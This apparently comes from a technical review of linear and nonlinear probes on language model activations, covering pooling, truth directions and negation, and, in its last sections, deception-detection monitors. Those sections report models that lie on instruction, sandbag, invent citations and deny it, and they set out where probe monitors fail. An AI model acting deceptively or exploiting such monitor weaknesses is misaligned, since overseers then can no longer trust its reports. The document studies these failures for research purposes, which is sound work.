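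Agarwal also trained a two-layer MLP on the averaged features. On the five hardest concepts, its AUROC was 0.008 to 0.18 lower than the linear probe's. Weighting the tokens by their influence on the model's output, which takes a separate backward pass, didn't help either. Agarwal concludes that the chosen layers don't represent these concepts well, so better pooling can't recover them. However, the MLP results are inconsistent, because the paper also lists legal formality and negation among the concepts on which the MLP outperformed the linear probe by at least 0.03 on two of the models.

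The ranking of concepts largely follows the way Agarwal built the negative examples. For academic tone, the positives are arXiv abstracts and the negatives are Reddit posts, so a probe can succeed by recognising the subject or the website. For the five hardest concepts, the negatives are edited copies of the positives. This removes the easy cues, so the comparison can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the concepts and how much from the negatives. The sources of the passages don't fully explain the ranking, because "planning" scored highest (0.96) even though its positives and negatives come from the same three sources.

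How the direction was computed mattered more than how the tokens were pooled. Averaged over all concepts and pooling methods, difference-of-means directions scored 0.737, logistic regression 0.731 and RepE 0.591, while the best pooling method scored only 0.016 higher than using only the last token. A good score did not mean that a direction could steer a model, since adding the directions to the models' activations usually made little difference to how often the concept appeared in their text.

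### How averaging removes a local distinction

A few words in a passage of several hundred can determine whether it expresses causation or conditionality. Suppose 4 of 400 tokens carry the concept, and each shifts by 4 along some direction. Suppose also that individual tokens vary along this direction with a standard deviation of 1, and that differences in subject and style make passages vary along it with a standard deviation of 0.2.

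For a probe that reads one marked token, the two groups are 4 apart with a spread of √(1 + 0.04) = 1.02, which gives an AUROC of 0.997. Averaging over all 400 tokens, of which only 4 are marked, shrinks the gap to 4 × 4/400 = 0.04. It also removes most of the variation between tokens but none of the variation between passages, so the spread is still 0.21 and the AUROC falls to 0.55. The features of the individual tokens are the same in both cases. A nonlinear probe can't recover the lost information from the average, because its input is the same two overlapping groups.

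For conditionality in Llama, AUROC falls from 0.75 when averaging the last four tokens to 0.69 for the last eight, 0.59 for the last sixteen and 0.42 for the whole passage. The last tokens can do well because each token's features draw on everything before it, so the model may have gathered the information there. The first token can't contain any information about the rest of the passage, and its average score over all concepts and models is 0.50. Averaging all tokens worked better than using only the last four for deference, whose signal is more widespread and whose passages are much shorter.

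Agarwal recommends averaging the features within each quarter of a passage and then averaging the four results. This method had the best overall score (0.780, compared with 0.770 for plain averaging and 0.764 for the last token), but the recommendation is hard to interpret. When the quarters are equal in length, the method gives exactly the plain average, and when a passage doesn't divide evenly, the weights change only slightly. The two methods should therefore score almost the same on conditionality, but they differ by 0.08. Either the code departs from the definition or tiny changes in the features can change these scores a lot. Agarwal also reports that the method beat the last token on every concept of medium difficulty in every model, but the last token scored 0.20 higher on conditionality in Llama.

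A probe can instead learn which tokens to read. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes with two weight vectors, q and v. The score of a passage with token features h₁, …, h_T is

Σ a_t (h_t · v), where a_t = exp(h_t · q) / Σ_s exp(h_s · q).

The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v is the direction along which the probe reads the concept. In the example above, suppose q gives each of the four marked tokens 100 times the weight of any other token. The marked tokens receive 400/(400 + 396), or about half, of the total weight, and the distance between the groups rises from 0.04 to about 2. The probe still reads every token along the single direction v, so the gain comes from weighting some tokens more heavily, not from a curved boundary.

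### Scores below chance

PoolBench's hardest concepts have AUROCs of about 0.4, whereas dilution by averaging would bring them down only to 0.5. With 700 passages in each class, the AUROC of random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the 0.41 for causation in Llama is about six standard deviations below chance. The probe has learned a pattern that ranks held-out passages in the wrong order more often than the right one.

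The edited copies could produce such a pattern. Suppose a passage with causal language and its copy without the causal words have nearly the same pooled features, t, measured from the average of all passages. If the original is one of n positive training examples and the copy is in the test set, the difference-of-means direction includes the term t/n, which raises the copy's score by ‖t‖²/n, towards the wrong label. If the copy is in the training set and the original is in the test set, the original's score falls by the same amount. The probe learns to associate the passage's subject, such as a certain hospital budget, with the presence or absence of causal language.

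Splitting passages into five folds at random would separate about 80% of originals from their copies. A more flexible probe can memorise individual passages better, so it should score further below chance, as the MLP did. Ordinary overfitting to noise would not explain scores below chance, because it leaves held-out scores near 0.5.

If this is what happened, the five low scores are not evidence that the models fail to represent causation or hedging. Keeping each pair in the same fold would remove the effect. Training a probe on the difference between the two versions would also remove it, because the shared subject cancels out. Until someone runs such a test, PoolBench supports only the conclusion that neither of its two kinds of probe could detect these concepts from pooled features under this procedure.

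### Predicting whether a model will succeed

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, report a case where a nonlinear probe did better than a linear one. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activations after it had processed the question but before it began to answer. One of the models was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. For mathematics, the model answered each question five times, and its most common answer counted as its final one.

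As the model's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its accuracy on one set of problems rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. An MLP probe's AUROC was 0.79 at low effort, 0.67 at medium and 0.76 at high. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leaves the information in the features but makes it less linearly separable. In their other predictions at high effort, the MLP doesn't show the same gain over the linear probe.

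| Prediction at high effort | Measure | Training questions | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in mathematics | AUROC | Up to 6,000 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| At least one of five programs passes the tests | AUROC | 458 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Success rate on competition mathematics | Rank correlation | 640 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Difficulty of the same questions for people | Rank correlation | 640 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

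(A rank correlation of 1 means that the probe puts the questions in exactly the right order, and 0 means no relation.)

The MLP outperforms the linear probe only on the task with the most training data. Its hidden layer has 256 units, each with its own weight for every feature, so a few hundred questions may be too few to train it. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small coding model, on which the linear probe scored 0.91 and the MLP 0.56.

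The MLP's lead of 0.76 to 0.64 is an average over three test sets, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 questions. The model answered 93.3% of them correctly, which leaves two failures. With so few failures, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.21. A gap of 0.36 on AIME alone would produce the entire 0.12 lead in the average, so chance variation on AIME could account for much of it. Separate scores for the two larger sets would show whether the gain holds without AIME.

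The last two rows of the table compare a broad concept, how hard a question is for people, with a narrower one, how hard it is for the model itself. Probes predicted human difficulty better in every model tested on these questions, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Part of the difference for GPT-OSS-20B may come from the labels. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated its success rate from five attempts, so the rate could take only six values, and a model that usually succeeds gets the same value on most questions.

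### Sparse autoencoders as probes

A probe can also take its input from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a few active components called latents. Many latents respond to a recognisable theme. There are two reasons to expect a probe on latents to be good at detecting fine concepts. The rewriting is nonlinear, so it may expose information that a linear probe on the original features can't use. It may also concentrate a concept in a few latents, which the probe could then select, and Fan and Fan's simulation showed that selecting features can help a lot when labels are few.

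Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, including tasks such as spotting front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Most results come from the last token at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with methods that used the original features, which were logistic regression (with and without compression), nearest neighbours, an MLP and XGBoost.

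Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to select a probing method for each dataset, once with sparse-autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without them, and then compared the test scores. Reporting the best test score from many probes would have favoured whichever method had the most variants. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they selected a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered the average test score.

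They then made the tasks harder. In one series they cut the training set to as few as two examples, and in another they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Based on validation results, they now chose sparse-autoencoder probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average test score still did not improve. In a third series they flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation labels would have been just as unreliable, so they compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average.

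One reason may be that a latent can be narrower than the concept it seems to match. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it responds mainly to the English words. On eight datasets with this kind of shift, sparse-autoencoder probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

The latents were more useful for finding faults in the datasets. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to relabel 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote differed from the original label in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the latent matched the new labels much more often than a logistic regression trained on the old ones did. A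 low score on grammaticality may therefore reflect wrong labels as well as weak features.

In another dataset, a latent that responds mainly to punctuation separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe on the last token could score well without detecting anything about the writing. The researchers could have found the faults in both datasets with ordinary logistic regression.

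Their pooling results show how a weak baseline can make a complex probe look better than it is. On 60 of the datasets, probes that took each latent's highest value over all tokens beat ordinary last-token probes 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probes could also use several tokens, through the learned weights described above, the figure fell to 8.7%.

### Levels of Bloom's taxonomy

Linear probes can also do well on fairly fine text labels. Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education, sorts questions by the kind of thinking they require into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) trained six-way logistic regressions on the last token's activations in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The dataset had 1,128 questions, 188 for each level.

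Accuracy reached about 90%, or 0.88 after correction for chance. It crossed 90% at layer 2 in Qwen3-4B, at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek variant, and at layer 11 in Gemma-3-4B. Wording alone can account for much of this accuracy, because questions at the lowest level often begin with "define" or "list" and those at the highest with "design". A classifier that used only word counts, with more weight on rarer words, reached 73%, so the activations add about 17 points.

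Most errors are between adjacent levels, such as analyze and evaluate, and the probes never confused remember with create. However, they repeatedly confused apply with create, perhaps because both often use instructions such as "write" or "build". Raimondi and Gabbrielli take the errors between adjacent levels as a sign that the models represent the levels in order. If the levels lay along a line, a yes-or-no linear probe for a middle level such as apply would fail for the same reason as the probe for country. The six-way probe could still assign each question to the nearest level.

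But errors between adjacent levels could also come from the labels, since teachers often disagree about which of two adjacent levels applies. Raimondi and Gabbrielli measured distances only between the averages of adjacent levels, so these distances can't show whether distant levels are further apart.

They also pushed activations towards the average for "create" and found that the predicted level rose by about 1 to 1.5. A probe made this prediction, so moving activations towards one of its classes was likely to raise the predicted level regardless of how the model used the change. Moderate pushes at early layers sometimes made the generated text more analytical in wording, while pushes at later layers often made it repetitive.

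The questions were free-form queries by computer science students and multiple-choice items from an educational dataset. Each level had the same number of questions, but the mix of sources may have differed between levels, so a probe could have used a question's format as a clue to its level. Training on one source and testing on the other would show how much of the 90% depends on format.

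## Probes for true and false statements

Most test sets contain only true statements and false ones, which makes truth look like a coarse label. But true statements also tend to be more predictable as text than false ones, and more people believe them, so a probe that separates the two classes may be responding to any of these properties. To find out which, researchers test probes on statements that have some of the properties but not others. The simplest of these statements contain the word "not".

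### Probes that fail on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". They trained a classifier on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. OPT-6.7B itself scored 54% when given a few labelled examples and asked whether each statement was true. The classifier was an MLP with three hidden layers, so these scores don't establish that truth is linearly decodable.

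Few of the statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA-30B and tested it on negated versions of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, with the other topic's negations in training |
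|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The classifier was 37% accurate on the negated statements, about half of which were true, so reversing its answers would make it 63% accurate. It had found a property that goes with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it was probably not detecting truth.

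They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. CCS trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, and rewards confident probabilities that add up to one. A probe can meet this goal by detecting "not" and ignoring truth. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. CCS subtracts the average features of the affirmative and negated statements separately, which is meant to remove the signal from "not". This prevents a linear probe from using the difference between the averages, but these probes were small MLPs, which can use other differences.

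### A worked example: how negation reverses a probe

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the reversal with two directions in feature space. They approximate the feature vector of a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average for statements of the same topic and polarity. The number τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but negation reverses the order, so true negated statements score lower along t_P than false negated ones.

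Suppose t_G = (1, 0), t_P = (0, 1.5) and μ = 0. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative sentences has the direction t_G + t_P = (1, 1.5). If half of the training sentences are negated, the t_P parts cancel and the direction is (1, 0).

| Statement | Position | Score, affirmative training | Score, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 1.5) | 3.25 | 1 |
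| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −1.5) | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −1.5) | −1.25 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 1.5) | 1.25 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmative sentences gets both negated sentences wrong. In general, its score for a true negated sentence is ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖², so it swaps true and false for negated sentences whenever t_P is longer than t_G.

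With noise of standard deviation 1 in each direction, this probe correctly classifies 96% of affirmative sentences and 24% of negated ones. The probe trained on balanced data correctly classifies 84% of both. Its accuracy on affirmative sentences is 12 points lower because it cannot use t_P. A nonlinear classifier that also detected "not" could reverse how it uses the second coordinate for negated sentences and reach 96% on both kinds.

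The example also suggests another explanation for the poor scores after Levinstein and Herrmann added negations: the training set may have had too few of them. If a share q of the training sentences is negated, the difference-of-means direction is t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P. Their training set for scientific facts had 550 negated sentences and about 16,000 others, so q was about 3%. In the example, this raises accuracy on negated sentences only from 24% to 26%, and the probe gets most negated sentences wrong until q passes 28%. Their MLP learned more from the few negations than the example's probe does, but its failure is weak evidence against a general truth direction.

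### Likely text and true text

In the table, "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have the same second coordinate. The direction t_P therefore indicates whether the claim without "not" is true, or perhaps only whether Paris and France belong together. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) discusses a feature like this, called "close association". Associated words are also more predictable. For statements about city locations, the correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text is 0.85, and for Spanish–English translations it is 0.95. For the negated versions, the correlations are −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model ranks "France" as the most probable country.

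To test whether truth probes detect only predictable text, researchers built a control set of 10,000 nonfactual passages, each ending in either the most likely or the 100th most likely next token according to LLaMA-13B. Probes trained on this set accurately classified Spanish translations as true or false, but scored below chance on some sets where probable statements tend to be false. The model's features therefore contain information about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

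Each truth dataset follows one template, such as "x is larger than y", so statements within a set differ in little besides their truth. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, logistic regression, difference-of-means and CCS probes trained on number comparisons, with both "larger" and "smaller", were all over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations. The two sets share neither a subject nor a template, so a probe that had learned only facts about numbers would not transfer. Training on statements together with their opposites generally improved transfer.

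However, the direction that separates true from false was not always the same for different types of statements. The directions for "larger" and "smaller" statements were opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model. The directions for city statements and their negations changed similarly across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, from opposite in early layers to perpendicular and finally to roughly the same.

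Bürger and colleagues' formula can describe this sequence. Affirmative sentences separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the cosine between these two directions is

(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²).

It is close to −1 when t_P dominates, 0 when both are equally long, and close to 1 when t_G dominates. On this account, the model represents association first and truth more strongly later, and whether a probe reverses on negations depends on the layer.

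### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses these directions. They gave it statements about Spanish translations, each followed by "This statement is:", and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They then added the probe's direction to the activations of false statements, scaled so that the probe would give the average false statement the same score as the average true one. The normalised indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability gap, divided by the original difference between true and false statements. For example, if the average gap is 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the intervention raises the gap for false statements to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 1 means that the model labels the altered false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. They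 also ran the reverse test, subtracting the direction from the activations of true statements.

The table shows the effects in LLaMA-2-13B.

| Training set of the probe | False to true, logistic regression | False to true, difference of means | True to false, logistic regression | True to false, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City statements | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| City statements and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
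| "Larger" and "smaller" statements | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.54 |

The logistic regression and difference-of-means probes classified the translations about equally well, but their directions had very different effects. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from features that interfere with classification, which can also move it away from the direction the model uses. The difference in effects was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found the same advantage for difference-of-means directions when steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards deception or awareness of high stakes. Logistic regression steered better for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim.

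The last row of the table limits what the interventions prove. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text shifted the model's verdicts substantially, even though its probe classified truth poorly on other datasets. The test used affirmative translations, where probability and truth almost coincide. Repeating it on negated translations would help separate the two, because a direction for probable text should then shift the verdicts the wrong way.

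### Two directions and two 94% figures

Bürger and colleagues estimated t_G and t_P by least squares from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations, using equal numbers of statements from six topics and their negations. On held-out topics, t_G separated true from false statements with an AUROC near 1, for both affirmative and negated statements. t_P had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones, as the formula predicts. They found a similar pattern in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 families.

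To check whether two directions are enough, the researchers subtracted each dataset's overall average from its features, then averaged the features of true and false statements separately. The two main directions of variation explained over 60% of the differences among these averages. Six topics and two polarities allow at most 12 independent differences, so two directions would explain about 17% if all 12 were equally large and unrelated. Adding German sentences and statements joined by "and" or "or" revealed no third direction of comparable size. But after the researchers removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. It failed on other topics, which suggests that it used features specific to cities.

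The TTPD classifier measures an input's position along t_G and along a direction that separates affirmative from negated sentences. It then fits a logistic regression to these two numbers, so the threshold can differ between the two kinds of sentence. It scored 94% in two separate tests.

| Method | New topics, same sentence forms | Clear lies and truthful replies in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
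| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

TTPD was no better than logistic regression on new topics. Its advantage appeared in the role-play test, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct played characters such as an estate agent who needs to sell a house with termites. The first author sorted the model's 208 replies by hand, and the 94% figure covers the 104 he judged unambiguous, 49 of which were lies. With so few replies, TTPD's lead over the difference-of-means probe amounts to three or four more replies classified correctly. The researchers also note that they tested only a limited range of statements, and that other types might add further directions.

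### Activations and centroids

To keep probes from reading properties that the network ignores, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, propose replacing the activations with a vector that depends on what the network does next. For a part of the network that computes outputs f₁, …, f_m from inputs x₁, …, x_d, entry j of this vector, the centroid, is

∂f₁/∂x_j + ∂f₂/∂x_j + … + ∂f_m/∂x_j,

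which is how fast the sum of the outputs changes with input j. If later steps discard a feature, the activations may still separate its values while the centroids do not. Walker and colleagues checked this on pictures of clothing to which they had added colours. A linear probe on the activations could read the colour even when it was unrelated to the network's task. A probe on the centroids could read it only to the extent that colour helped with the task.

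Walker and colleagues then trained difference-of-means probes on Marks and Tegmark's likely and unlikely text, using layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on the truth datasets. Probes trained on centroids transferred better than probes trained on activations. They think this suggests that centroids capture the act of producing a true statement. But the training labels only marked how likely a token was, so the experiment doesn't show whether centroids would also help a probe trained on truth. Training both kinds of probe on balanced affirmative and negated statements would compare them more directly.

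### Statements that are neither true nor false, and unknown facts

Some statements are ambiguous or debatable, but a two-way probe must label each one true or false. Azaria and Mitchell encountered this problem when they tested their classifier on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7B. Human judges labelled "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" false, although Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter. The classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true, compared with 49% for the judges, and its best accuracy was 64% with a threshold of 0.5 for "true". Raising the threshold to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%. The classifier may have been labelling any plausible-sounding sentence true.

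*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third label, "neither", to "true" and "false". Its method, sAwMIL, combines multiple-instance learning with conformal prediction. Multiple-instance learning trains on one label per group of feature vectors, such as those for the tokens of a statement, without labels for which vectors carry the evidence. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled examples to set how much evidence a label needs.

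How well a linear probe can detect the third label, "neither", depends on where those statements lie relative to true and false ones. Suppose true, "neither" and false statements have averages of 2, 0 and −2 along the truth direction, with noise of standard deviation 1. A yes-or-no linear probe for "neither" then fails for the same reason as the probe for "country" in BlueDot's puzzle. A three-way linear probe with boundaries at 1 and −1 correctly classifies 84% of true and false statements but only 68% of "neither" statements. If "neither" statements instead differ from the others along a separate direction, a yes-or-no linear probe can also detect them.

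A probe can also fail because the model may have no information about whether a statement is true. With Llama-2-7B, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was right on 92% of statements about cities and 69% of those about chemical elements. They suspect that the model was trained on much more text about cities. If so, the features lack some of the facts about elements, and no probe could recover them. But the classifier was not trained on elements, so poor transfer between topics could also explain the gap. Training a probe on elements would help distinguish these explanations.

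### What is true, believed or claimed

Researchers can train a truth probe only on statements whose truth they can establish. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this makes it very hard to rule out some other properties that the probe might be detecting instead of truth. A probe that detected "true and easy to verify online", "commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community" would score well on all their original datasets. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge the same limit, since they deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements.

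Role-play separates truth from what a speaker believes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to adopt personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 human-reviewed responses. Many of the probes failed, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona. This comparison is stricter because a probe can score well just by recognising the persona if most false answers come from a conspiracy theorist and most true ones from an ordinary assistant. Bürger, a member of the team, had run a role-play test in 2024 that paired scenarios with and without a reason to lie, so the probes in that test could have relied on cues in the scenario.

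A model's statements can also differ from its own beliefs. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested two activation probes and a classifier based on output probabilities on 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, that lied on instruction. All three detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. All three detectors did much worse on these models. A language model that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this method had an advantage because the same reasoning was used to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

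Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead without stating anything false, so even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception.

### One truth direction or several correlated features

These results could mean that language models have a general truth direction, which probes miss when their training sets are too narrow, or that probes combine several features that usually go with truth, such as association, probability and common belief. The dispute continues. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites both work on a "universal truthfulness hyperplane" and a 2025 study by Azizian and colleagues, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*.

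A simple model shows where the readings differ. Suppose a statement's features are a sum of a truth part t₀ and parts t₁, t₂ and so on for other properties, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the difference-of-means direction is proportional to

t₀ + r₁t₁ + r₂t₂ + …,

where r₁ is the correlation between the first of the other properties and truth in the training set, and so on. Both readings accept that the correlated parts enter the probe. They disagree about whether a substantial t₀ remains once a training set reduces all the correlations to zero.

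| New data | Prediction if there is a general truth direction | Prediction if probes find several correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| A type of statement absent from a varied, balanced training set | The probe works without retraining | The probe works only if the old correlations hold, and may score below chance |
| More types of statement added to training | The direction soon stops changing | The direction shifts whenever a correlation breaks |
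| True statements that the model has learned but most people reject | The probe scores them as true | A probe that relies on common belief scores them as false |
| Correct and incorrect answers from one persona | The probe separates them | The probe fails if it relied on the persona or its beliefs |

Probes transfer from number comparisons to Spanish, and from plain statements to German and to sentences with "and" or "or", which fits the first reading better. The persona results fit the second better, although a general direction could also represent what the current speaker treats as true. An ordinary set of facts cannot rule this out, because its implied speaker usually believes what is true. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data in which truth isn't correlated with such properties. Researchers can do this for negation, probability and persona by choosing the sentences, but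 they can't label a statement as true without some way to verify it.

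## Probes that monitor for deception and harmful requests

A company that runs a language model can apply a probe to every conversation with almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the activations. But the probe has to make fine distinctions, since a deceptive answer to an awkward question can resemble an honest one, and an attacker's question about a software flaw can resemble a system administrator's. Harmless conversations also usually far outnumber harmful ones, so most of a probe's alarms can be false even when its error rate is low.

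### Deception probes from Apollo Research

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research trained logistic regressions on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. Both examples in each training pair contain the same model reply, an unfinished true fact from Azaria and Mitchell's collection. They differ only in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), which describes the assistant as honest in one example and deceptive in the other. Bajwa and Poesio, who reused the design, give the example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The last five words are missing, so the model could still complete the fact truthfully or falsely. Because the replies match, the difference in activations should reflect the model's intention.

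The test scenarios are quite different. In one, called Roleplaying, the system prompt gives the model a character with a reason to lie. In others, the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations (sandbagging). On Roleplaying, the probe separated deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.964. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, it detected 96% of the deceptive ones.

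Those ordinary replies answer everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The 1% figure therefore does not apply to the hard negatives, which here are honest replies from characters with a reason to lie.

Cooney also found that the released code seems to set the threshold differently from the published method. It uses the 99th percentile of all token scores, although the probe classifies a reply by its average token score. Correcting this lowered detection on Roleplaying from 96% to 73.2%. One possible reason is that long replies dominate the pool of tokens. Suppose 98 replies have 200 tokens each, and two have 5 high-scoring tokens each. The two short replies supply 0.05% of the tokens and hardly affect the percentile, but each counts as one false alarm, so the real false alarm rate could be 2% or more.

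### Lies about the model itself

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects lies that models told because of a prompt or their training. Apollo's type of probe had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. Some of the lies are about the model's own knowledge. For example, one model adapts its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing it.

The 13 models that Cooney trained to hold hidden beliefs tell more lies of this kind. Some invent academic citations in answers about AI safety, others deliberately fail mathematics questions in English, and all deny it when asked. The Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to rank lies above honest replies. Much of the failure probably came from a threshold that no longer separated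 the two groups well. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold for an AUROC of 0.75 would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68.

To test whether the fine-tuning or the type of lie caused the failure, Cooney gave an unmodified model the gender instructions in its system prompt. The Apollo-style probe still had a balanced accuracy of only 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it performs poorly on this type of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe instead reads the activations at the point where the model answers whether it has just lied. It scored 0.85 on the prompted version but a median of 0.65 on the fine-tuned models, which suggests that fine-tuning disrupted the signal it relies on.

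Faults in the test sets may explain some of the low scores. In one *Liars' Bench* setting, a wrong answer in a harmful context counts as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney's automated check contradicted 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest ones. Also, a model that has learned to make a false statement may have come to believe it, or may produce it by reflex. In either case, a perfect lie detector would find no lie, and the test would count this as an error.

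### Misleading truths and the influence of the prompt

Berger found that some models can mislead without stating anything false, which is a problem for any probe that detects falsehood. Apollo's training pairs could in principle help, because the replies contain only true text and the label depends on the context. Bajwa and Poesio trained five probes on such pairs with Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version that have identical replies. Four probes had AUROCs above 0.95. On Roleplaying, where the context is the same and the replies differ, the best probe had an AUROC of only 0.706.

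These probes may therefore respond more to the system prompt than to the reply. To check this in their persona test, von Klinski and colleagues scored each answer twice, first after the system prompt that produced it and then after the persona's prompt.

Another experiment tested whether probes distinguish true answers from answers that follow instructions. One question asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offers "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. The table shows AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for ranking true answers above false ones.

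| Probe | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style, honest or deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play training | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first and third probes learned from examples in which the system prompt asked for honesty or deception, and both fell below chance when the honest and deceptive answers had the same prompt. The DolusChat probe's training examples pair a truthful and a dishonest reply to the same prompt, and its score barely changed. But the truthful replies repeat information from the system prompt and the dishonest ones contradict it, which may be why this probe did worst on the obedience test.

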